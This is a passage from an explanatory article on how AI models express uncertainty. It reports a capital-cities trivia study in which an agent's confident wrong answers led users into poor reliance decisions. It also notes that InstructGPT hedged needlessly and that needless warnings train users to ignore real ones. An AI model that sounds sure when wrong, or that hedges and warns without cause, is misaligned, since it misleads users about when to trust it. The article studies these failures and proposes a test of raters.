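The same researchers found that people make good use of doubt when a model expresses it at the right times. Participants played a trivia game about capital cities with an AI agent, deciding each time whether to rely on its answer or look it up later. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty. If the agent sounded sure only when it was right, participants made the correct decision 97% of the time. In another group, the agent gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. That group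 made the correct decision only 86% of the time in the rounds without misleading wording, compared with 98% for a group in which the agent had wrongly expressed doubt about five correct answers. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers excluded the worst-scoring fifth to remove careless players, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### InstructGPT's unnecessary doubts

InstructGPT had the opposite problem: it hedged too much, which Ouyang and colleagues blamed partly on their instruction to reward humility. Asking people for preferences therefore doesn't inevitably produce the bias that Zhou and colleagues found.

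Rewarding caution does little to prevent hallucination if raters can't tell when caution is justified. Users who see needless warnings may also learn to ignore the ones that matter.

An evaluator could measure how raters respond to hedging by showing them the same answer with and without a hedge, on questions with known answers. Raters who can judge the facts should prefer the plain version when the answer is right and the hedged version when it is wrong. If they prefer the same version in both cases, they are responding to the wording, and a model trained on their choices will learn a tone rather than when to hedge.
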